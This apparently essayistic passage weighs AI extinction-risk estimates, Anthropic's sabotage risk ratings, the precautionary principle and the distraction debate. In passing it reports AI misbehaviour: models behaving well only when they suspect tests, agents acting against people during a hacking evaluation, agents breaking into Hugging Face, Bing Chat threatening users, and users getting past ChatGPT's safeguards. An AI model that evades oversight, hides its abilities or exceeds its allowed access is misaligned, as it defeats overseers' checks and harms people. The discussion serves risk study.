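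The US Congress then asked NASA to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region. Progress has been slower. In *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, Grav, Mainzer and Masiero (2023) estimated that astronomers had catalogued about 38% of these objects, and expected the figure to reach about 76% after a new NASA space telescope had operated for five years. Criticism has mainly concerned money and time. *An Early Warning System for Asteroid Impact* (2010) describes a National Research Council report that found a severe conflict between the search's cost and its deadline, and suggested that 2030 might be more realistic.

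*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) estimates that an object of this size hits the Earth about once in 11,000 years, and that none of the known ones has a meaningful chance of doing so. The estimate comes from a simulation of five million asteroids in which only three hit the Earth. If only two had hit, the estimate would have been about once in 17,000 years. The undiscovered asteroids probably have orbits like those already found, unless every survey has missed the same kind of asteroid.

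Astronomers can make mistakes too, but a wrong orbit for one asteroid doesn't affect the calculations for the others, whereas a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument could undermine the whole case. *Completeness of Impact Monitoring* (2018) describes a routine check on asteroid calculations, in which the operators of two independent systems, one in Pisa and one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compare results before they announce any serious risk.

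### What carries over to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor regard asteroids as an exception because their probabilities rest on good data and theory. AI has no theory like nuclear physics that would let someone calculate a wide safety margin, and no natural precedent like the cosmic ray collisions that planets have survived. But *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that AI isn't unique in lacking objective probabilities, since the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to draw on either.

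Searching for dangers one at a time, as astronomers do, is more promising, but for AI it is harder to know when the search is nearly complete. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they haven't found, whereas nobody knows how many ways an AI system could go wrong, and companies keep building new systems. The danger also depends on what people do, such as how much freedom they give a system and whether competition makes them hurry. Observing AI models is less reliable than observing asteroids, because some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

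Another difficulty, which Johnson describes in the case of the LHC, is that a safety review may need knowledge that only the experiment can provide, as with Hawking radiation. Similarly, developers may not be able to tell how a much more capable model will behave until they have trained it. Unlike a collider, though, a model can be tested at each stage of its training, so developers may find some problems before it is finished.

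The formula from *Probing the Improbable* matters less for most estimates of AI risk than for estimates of collider risk, because most AI estimates aren't tiny. For example, adding one in a million to a 10% risk barely changes it.

But the formula is a serious problem for anyone who puts the danger near zero. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure of an argument that AI can't become dangerous enough to cause extinction. The risk is one in a million if the argument is sound, and without it the sceptic would accept the superforecasters' 0.38%. The overall risk is then about 0.05 × 0.0038, or one in 5,000. To get it down to even two in a million, the sceptic would have to put the chance of a flaw at no more than about one in 3,800, and few arguments about a technology that nobody has built yet deserve that much confidence.

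### Anthropic's "low" rating

AI companies also review the safety of their own systems, and Anthropic has published some of the most detailed reasoning. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August 2026 report and kept it there for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

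The August rating rests on eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It says each of these makes such misalignment unlikely or somewhat unlikely, so much of its confidence comes from combining them.

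As with the collider arguments, combining checks works only if they don't all fail together. If four checks would each miss a dangerous model one time in five, and their mistakes were independent, all four would miss it only one time in 625. But if a model could fool all four in the same way, for instance by behaving well whenever it suspected a test, they would all miss it one time in five. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that they may have stronger hidden abilities. Another of the eight claims is that the report's list of threats is sufficient. This kind of claim is the hardest to check from inside the argument, because it says that nothing important has been left out.

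Anthropic has already found mistakes in its assessments. It disclosed a gap in a filter meant to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by a security blogger, notes that the gap went unnoticed for eleven months and that Anthropic revised an earlier rating because of it. Anthropic made a smaller correction in June, to a summary that gave the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "low" when the full assessment said "very low". Kent found similar misprints in the collider papers. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these corrections, but they are also evidence that the chance of a flaw is well above one in a thousand.

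Outsiders do some checking. METR reviewed the 2025 report, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) also assessed how far Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. METR was not paid for this, and Anthropic gave it some information. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. That is more independent than a review by a laboratory's own staff, but finding that a model can't fully automate research is different from checking the argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for misalignment, though he describes Anthropic's ratings in general as "a function of vibes" that usually lead to good decisions.

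Kent wanted people to agree on how much risk was acceptable before an experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in it to investigate the risk well in advance. AI companies could adopt both proposals, and the first would give a word like "low" a definite meaning. Competition makes the second harder to carry out. Brookhaven could have removed any risk from RHIC by leaving it switched off, but if Anthropic held back a model while outsiders spent a year examining it, another company could release one just as dangerous in the meantime.

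## Precaution and the burden of proof

Anthropic tries to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A government could instead leave AI companies alone until critics show that a catastrophe is likely. When there is little evidence, neither side can prove much, so the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. People who want companies to bear it often appeal to the precautionary principle, but that name covers several principles, some much stricter than others.

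### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak version because it rules out only one reason for inaction. A minister who followed it couldn't reject research on AI risk just because nobody had proved the risk was real, but could still reject it as too expensive or unlikely to help.

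Strong versions of the precautionary principle go much further. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature says that activities "should not proceed" when their possible harmful effects are not fully understood. Scientists, officials and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 added that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an activity.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) quotes both texts and rejects the strong version because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a government that applied the strong version consistently would have to forbid them all. It would have to stop companies from training a more capable AI model, since nobody fully understands what the model would do. But it couldn't ban the training, because patients might die for lack of a drug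 that the model would have helped to find. It would even have to forbid studying the risks, since some AI agents acted against real people when Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well they could hack.

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle looks useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind a loss more than missing an equal gain, so a death AI causes troubles them more than a death it could have prevented. They also worry more about hazards that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves. This second bias probably makes people worry less about human extinction, because they have no memory of such an event to draw on.

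The objection doesn't apply to every kind of precaution. Sunstein accepts in *Paralyzing Principle* that it can make sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do against terrorism. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) defends precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic, and gives three grounds. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Second, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Third, risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, differs from uncertainty, where they can't.

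The first two grounds only require people to calculate expected losses more carefully and act on them sooner. The third is more radical, because without probabilities people can't calculate expected losses and need some other way to choose.

### Planning for the worst

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts both maximin and minimax regret as forms of precaution. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best available option would have.

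The two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to study a danger. For the homeowner with the cracked wall, a collapse costs 1,000 and new foundations cost 20. Suppose a survey costs 1.

| Choice | Cost if the house is sound | Cost if it would fall | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Fix the foundations at once | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
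| Pay for a perfect survey, then decide | 1 | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| Pay for an imperfect survey, then decide | 1 or 21 | 21 or 1,001 | 1,001 | 981 |

An owner who follows maximin fixes the foundations without waiting for a survey, even if the chance of collapse is one in a billion, whereas one who follows minimax regret pays for the perfect survey. Maximin is therefore a poor basis for a call for study, because anyone who follows it and has a sure remedy will use the remedy without doing the study. *There is no core to precaution* argues more broadly that no single decision rule can capture what precaution is.

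The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks maximin is reasonable only in special circumstances. Gardiner's Core Precautionary Principle, published in 2006, takes three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The other options have outcomes that they can't accept.

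The dangers also have to be realistic. According to Jeroen Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle all agree on this, though they disagree on other points.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction estimates implies that the first condition holds, and extinction plausibly meets the third. The second is the hardest to meet if the precaution is a halt to AI development, because someone with an incurable illness cares a great deal about what AI might discover. A modest research budget would meet it much more easily.

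A further problem with maximin affects Matthew Tokson's case for regulating AI. Tokson recommends maximin and concludes that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. But a regulation that cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% leaves the worst outcome just as bad, so maximin gives no reason to prefer it. Even a worldwide halt might not improve the worst outcome, since somebody could build the system in secret. The regulation may still be a good idea because it makes extinction less likely, but that argument requires at least rough probabilities.

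### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, bases his argument on probability in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a reply to an editorial in *Nature*. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The break-even probability also falls as the possible loss grows.

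Price bases this on the philosopher Heather Douglas's account of error. A false negative is dismissing a real danger, and a false positive is believing in one that doesn't exist. Douglas observes that people choose which error to risk according to its consequences. An emergency room admits many healthy people to avoid sending home someone having a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

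If missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital, doctors should admit anyone whose chance of having a heart attack is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only when they are more than about 91% sure (10/11). Doctors and jurors who are equally good at judging evidence can therefore need very different amounts of it before they admit a patient or convict a defendant.

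Price concludes that people who would set aside a possible AI catastrophe carry a heavier burden of proof than people who would take it seriously. Expertise in AI isn't enough to meet that burden, because the expert also has to estimate realistically how likely they are to be wrong and judge whether that chance is low enough, given the stakes.

The hospital comparison depends on what happens to patients once they are admitted. A 1% threshold makes sense if they are only observed overnight, but it would be far too low if they all had open-heart surgery. Similarly, the threshold for studying a danger can be much lower than the threshold for halting the technology. Price's argument supports taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't establish how much anyone should give up to avoid it.

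### The *Challenger* and the airliner

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned managers in 1985 that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, they spent hours arguing for a delay, and their managers at first agreed. One NASA official replied that he was "appalled", and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died.

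NASA's management told the inquiry that it had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price chose a case in which the warning came true, so it can't show how often such warnings are false alarms. But waiting for warmer weather would have been a minor setback for NASA compared with losing a crew, so the engineers' request would have been reasonable even if most warnings like theirs were mistaken. A call for study resembles that request, but a call to halt AI for decades doesn't, because the delay itself could cause great losses. Price also admits that the engineers had an unusually strong claim to be heard, since they had designed the system they were worried about.

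Price offers the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every ten million flights. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times that limit, and even the 0.01% that Yann LeCun considers too high an estimate is 1,000 times the limit.

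Readers should treat those ratios with caution, because the airline figure is per flight and it isn't clear what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. One in ten million for each new model is a much weaker limit than one in ten million for the whole century. Other comparisons also give very different limits. For example, the British nuclear waste standard that Adrian Kent applied to particle colliders implies a limit of about 10<sup>-15</sup> per year.

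More seriously, nobody could show that a new technology meets such a limit, because the argument for its safety would have to be almost certainly free of mistakes. If companies had to prove a risk below one in ten million before training a model, they could never train one, and Price's bar would become the strong precautionary principle. The bar works better as a test of when people may ignore a danger, because failing the test then means only that someone should study the danger.

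### Extraordinary claims and alien invasions

Critics of AI safety sometimes reply that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a maxim the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. This seems to put the burden of proof back on those who warn of the risks.

Someone who predicts that AI will cause human extinction needs far more evidence than someone who wants to study the risk. Suppose both start with a one-in-a-million credence in extinction. By Bayes' theorem, raising that credence to 50% takes evidence that is a million times as probable if the prediction is true as if it is false. Raising it to one in 1,000, which may be enough to justify a study, takes a ratio of only about 1,000.

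The maxim also applies to confident reassurance. Someone who starts at 1% and wants to get below Price's one in ten million needs evidence that is about 100,000 times as probable if AI is safe as if it isn't. The maxim can't settle where to start, though. People who find superintelligence an extraordinary idea start with a lower credence than people who see it as the next step in a familiar trend.

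Alien invasion is a good test of whether a low bar would make every conceivable catastrophe worth studying. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasion, although it could also end humanity. Someone who took Price's bar literally would have to be more than 99.99999% sure that it won't happen before dismissing the possibility.

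At least some evidence supports that much confidence. The Earth is about 45 million centuries old, and nobody has found any trace of an alien invasion. By the same reasoning as for the driver with 1,000 safe trips, the risk is probably below about one in 15 million per century. As with the cosmic-ray argument, the true limit is weaker, because nobody would have survived to record an invasion. But there is no such record for AI, and companies are openly trying to build what people are worried about. An approaching starship like the one Alexander imagined would immediately meet the standard.

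A danger therefore needs some evidence behind it to justify precaution, as Gardiner's requirement of realism implies. Without that requirement, precaution would be paralysing again, because anyone can invent a catastrophe that a precaution might cause. For example, someone could suggest that aliens destroy every planet that stops developing AI. A government that took every conceivable danger seriously could neither let AI development continue nor stop it.

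But the requirement makes maximin harder to use. Calling a danger realistic means judging that its probability isn't negligible, so people who say they have no idea of the probabilities can't say which dangers are realistic. They need to know at least enough about the probabilities to treat the danger from AI differently from the danger from the aliens.

Price answers the charge of Pascal's mugging partly with the usual reply that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He adds that in practice one has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. But those people may share biases, so experts who aren't already worried should help judge the concern.

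### What precaution could cost

Regulation that prevents a catastrophe can also delay inventions that would save lives. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would one day prevent a tenth of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then lead to six million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points to prevent as many deaths in expectation as it caused. The table shows what share of the total risk a delay would have to remove.

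| Extinction risk without a delay | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75% of the risk | 7.5% of the risk |
| 0.38% | About 20% of the risk | More than the whole risk |
| 0.01% | More than the whole risk | More than the whole risk |

Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% could reasonably see a ten-year halt as cautious, but someone who shares the superforecasters' estimate would expect it to cause millions of deaths. The calculation leaves out future generations, whose inclusion would favour delay, and the possibility that AI will save far more or far fewer lives than I have assumed.

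Research that runs alongside development causes almost no deaths through delay, because nobody has to wait for it. But if compulsory tests held back the whole field by a month, the delay would lead to half a million deaths on the same assumption, so their supporters would have to show that the tests were likely to find something.

Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it impeded outweighed the harms it prevented, but he rejects the idea that uncertainty alone rules it out. Governments have long acted on dangers that nobody could measure precisely, including pandemics, climate change and genetically modified organisms, though Tokson concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

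### Who has to be convinced

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions on grounds of legitimacy as well as accuracy. They hold that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", so they put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions.

Tokson replies that this principle, if taken seriously, would invalidate many existing laws. That is right if the principle lets a single reasonable objector veto a law. But Narayanan and Kapoor also write that explanation matters more when a policy is expensive and its costs fall unevenly, and this milder demand is hard to reject. A company deserves better reasons for having to give up its main product than for having to fill in a form.

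The demand for justification can also count against AI companies. Reasonable people can reject a company's belief that its next model is safe, and a catastrophe would harm them too if the company were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with the power of the state, but states routinely stop people from imposing risks on others, for example by requiring pilots to have licences.

Price seems to put the burden of proof on people who would ignore the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor seem to put it on people who would restrict others because of it. They are discussing different decisions, so one can consistently believe that a danger is too serious to ignore and too poorly understood to justify a ban. Someone who believes both has good reason to support study. The legitimacy objection hardly applies to study, since a $10 million grant costs each American about three cents.

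### Waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Kapoor helped to write the report and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so the team includes people from both sides of the argument.

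The review covered evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. About seven months after that cut-off, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't refute the conclusion, but any government relying on the review would already have needed newer evidence.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies treated the failure to rule out a danger as a reason for precaution, much as Price recommends. The safeguards still let them release the models.

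Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that waiting for evidence of a risk can prevent that evidence from appearing, because companies decide what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Companies also have a reason not to write down dangers they notice, since the documents could be used against them in court.

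A clean safety record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the disaster. If the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, as NASA's engineers thought, there was still a 91% chance that all nine would succeed.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is procedural. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, since these can produce the missing knowledge.

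"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including government institutes, registration of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute. Narayanan and Kapoor also support compulsory reporting of harms, so people with very different views of extinction risk can agree on this kind of regulation.

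Process rules still restrict companies, and some are much more burdensome than others. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an outside assessment may require a company to reveal its most valuable secrets. Companies also fear that the information they disclose will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. This is a good response to the fear of stricter rules, but the benefits of each measure still have to justify its burden.

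Casper and colleagues also warn that calls for more evidence can be a tactic for delay, as they were when tobacco companies disputed the dangers of smoking. That example does not show that everyone who asks for more evidence is stalling, and Casper and colleagues caution against judging supporters of evidence-based policy as a single group. A better test is whether someone who asks for more evidence will support the measures that would produce it and will say beforehand what finding would change their mind.

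## The objection that study draws attention from present harms

Incident reports and outside assessments take money, expert time and political attention, which some critics would rather devote to harms that AI already causes. Ryan-Mosley (2023), in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, lists algorithms that discriminate when they score people for the risk of welfare fraud, and facial recognition that makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with white men. Few people have the skills to audit such systems, and a legislature can pass only so many AI laws in a year. If auditors and legislators spend that year on extinction risk, people wrongly flagged for fraud by an algorithm have to wait, perhaps because of a danger that doesn't exist. This can happen without anyone intending it because, according to BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), privacy breaches and biased algorithms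 look trifling next to annihilation.

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* made the objection in an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. In the passages that *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes, they called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for "serious discussion about actual risks" instead. That month at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called talk of existential risk "a diversion tactic" by people who had invested billions of dollars in AI companies. Gebru says Google fired her for raising concerns such as the environmental impact of large models.

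In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues criticised an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They objected that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power among a few people. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their systems produce.

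That letter asked for a pause, so one could reject it and still support studying the risks. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender criticised the research itself later that year in Scientific American, accusing corporate labs of "pseudoscientific research reports that misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related complaint after Jacob Coxon's resignation, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts that AI poses many real risks and that at least some people in AI companies sincerely fear extinction. But he thinks a decade of "Doomer" talk has mainly made those companies richer and more powerful, while the safety work funded as a result hasn't solved the core problem.

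### Whether present victims come first

The objection combines a factual claim, that studying catastrophe takes resources away from work on present harms, with an ethical one, that people who are already suffering should come first. It needs both claims. Putting present victims first is no reason to oppose research that takes nothing from them, and if the research does divert resources, critics still have to show that the victims had the better claim to those resources.

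Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch made the ethical claim at RightsCon, where she asked "Whose extinction?" and called the concern for humanity's future "a bit cynical" when AI was already harming marginalised people. A good argument for this view is that a company that has harmed someone owes that person a remedy, and funding research into something else doesn't provide one. But it is the company that owes the remedy, so it doesn't follow that a government or a charity should refuse to fund the research. A catastrophe in the next few decades would also mostly kill people who are alive now, including marginalised people.

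The earlier comparison between bednets and a $10 million study shows roughly how strong the priority would have to be. The bednets save about 2,700 children, and the study saves about 30,000 lives in expectation if the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%. A funder who accepts that figure would choose the bednets only if they valued a life threatened now more than 11 times as much as a life threatened by AI. At a 10% risk, the ratio is almost 300. At 0.01%, the bednets save more lives in expectation, so choosing them requires no special priority. The comparison is harder for most of the harms Gebru lists, because they rarely kill and people disagree about how to weigh them against deaths.

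The ethical dispute depends partly on how likely people think the catastrophe is. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström, a mathematician who thinks the risk is real, quotes her in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) and agrees that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving the resources elsewhere.

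### Testing for distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, tested whether hearing about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total. Between February and June 2024 they recruited 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then another 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups.

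Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. Those who had read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also drew attention from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

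| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
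| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual cut-off of 0.05 by chance. The adjusted figures correct for this. Only the first increase is clearly more than chance. The one decrease narrowly misses the cut-off, so it is weak evidence of distraction, and it didn't recur in the larger third study. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

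*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that talk of distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a minister with one budget has to choose between them. Reading five headlines is also very different from following the news for years. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

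### Budgets, laws and careers

Häggström points out that attention to one field can either reduce or increase attention to a neighbouring field. Suppose a government has 100 officials working on AI, 80 on present harms and 20 on catastrophic risks, and an alarming report leads it to raise the 20 to 50. If the total stays at 100, work on present harms loses 30 people. If the report also leads the government to raise the total to 140, work on present harms gains 10. Which of these happens is an empirical question.

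Häggström cites two early attempts to answer this objection. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially over the rest of 2023 after two open letters about advanced AI drew heavy coverage that spring. But the release of GPT-4 had made all of AI more newsworthy, so attention and resources for ethics might have grown even faster without the letters. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethical problems, though the experiment measured opinion rather than spending.

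*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses examples from US policy to assess this objection. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the testing of powerful models. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but these examples are easy to check. They show that politicians who hear warnings about extinction can still act on present harms, but not whether they would have done more without those warnings.

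More recently, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found it suspicious that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But that opposition grew after more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction, so the warnings can't have been a very effective distraction.

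The objection is more convincing when it concerns skilled people's time. A researcher who spends a year testing whether models hide their abilities can't spend the same year auditing a welfare algorithm. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes complaints that people worried about extinction are better at recruiting students and getting allies into influential positions. Some researchers lost their jobs for raising present harms, often at companies that now invest heavily in alignment. Others dispute that there is an imbalance. Settling the matter would require tracking grants, jobs and legislative time for several years, and comparing institutions that took up extinction risk with similar ones that didn't.

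### Work that serves both purposes

Besides addressing the burden of proof, Huw Price's reply to *Nature*, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that regulators have to deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks. It says limited resources are a reason to plan for them together, since separate specialists may work inefficiently. The disclosure rules that Gebru and colleagues want, for example, could help with both. An auditor could use a record of a model's training data to look for bias, and a safety researcher could use it to check whether the data included dangerous biology.

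Both groups also worry that companies control their systems poorly. Häggström quotes Scott Alexander, who wrote two weeks after ChatGPT's release that users had got round its safeguards to obtain racist slurs and instructions for making methamphetamine. Alexander thought people who wanted AI to be less racist and people who feared it would kill them should join forces, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs".

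Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks overlap only partly. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing bias from training data might do nothing about existential risk, and a test of whether an agent can break out of its computer reveals little about whom a bank refuses a loan. Sceptics can also use the overlap to argue against separate research on catastrophic risks. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, take extinction seriously and think that addressing current problems could help prevent it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* also argues that work on present concerns can counter longer-term risks, but uses this as a reason to refocus on the present. Swoboda and colleagues answer a similar argument by pointing out that researchers may have to study catastrophes to learn which present failings would lead to them.

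People who focus on AI's present harms and people who focus on its catastrophic risks agree more than their disputes suggest. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* finds that both camps blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for AI's harms, and that both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. They arguably differ mainly on how likely uncontrollable AI is. Many people don't fit into either camp.

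Häggström calls the two camps natural allies against those who want to develop AI with as few restrictions as possible. He expected each side to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, ranked AI takeover as a more serious threat than discrimination but added that discrimination needed to be "confronted urgently". Häggström complains that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres left out the remark about urgency when they quoted Hinton.

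Häggström works mostly on the safety side, and there are reasons to doubt the alliance between the camps. Torres argues that many safety researchers would join the race to superintelligence as soon as they thought alignment was solved. Häggström concedes that the heads of the three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and kept racing. The camps could therefore agree on incident reporting and still disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

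### Publicity, dangerous knowledge and dread

An expert who spends a year on a study can't spend it on other work, however well the study is done, but other drawbacks depend much more on how researchers run the study and announce the results. One such drawback is publicity for AI companies. Marcus writes that whenever people warn that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". *Nature*'s editors also thought that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment and fuelled a race between nations.

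The evidence that warnings cause investment is weak. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Lennard mentions that AI shares fell during the warnings of September 2026, the opposite of what Marcus would expect, though a few days of share prices prove little. Whether executives issue warnings to attract money is a separate question.

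A company that announces its model is too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's power. An independent report on how often the model's safeguards fail is much less flattering. The effect of research on a race to build advanced AI also depends on what the research finds. A government may hurry to build advanced AI if it learns that the technology could win a war, but it has less reason to if it learns that nobody could control the system.

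Research can also spread dangerous knowledge. Swoboda and colleagues describe how Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for information that is too dangerous to share widely. They can often reduce the danger by publishing the warning and withholding the designs, but this is harder when the method is itself the hazard, as with a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. However, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that if researchers come to see sharing safety work as risky, they may collaborate less and make less progress. A badly contained experiment can do harm even if nobody publishes anything, as Britain's AI Security Institute found with its hacking test.

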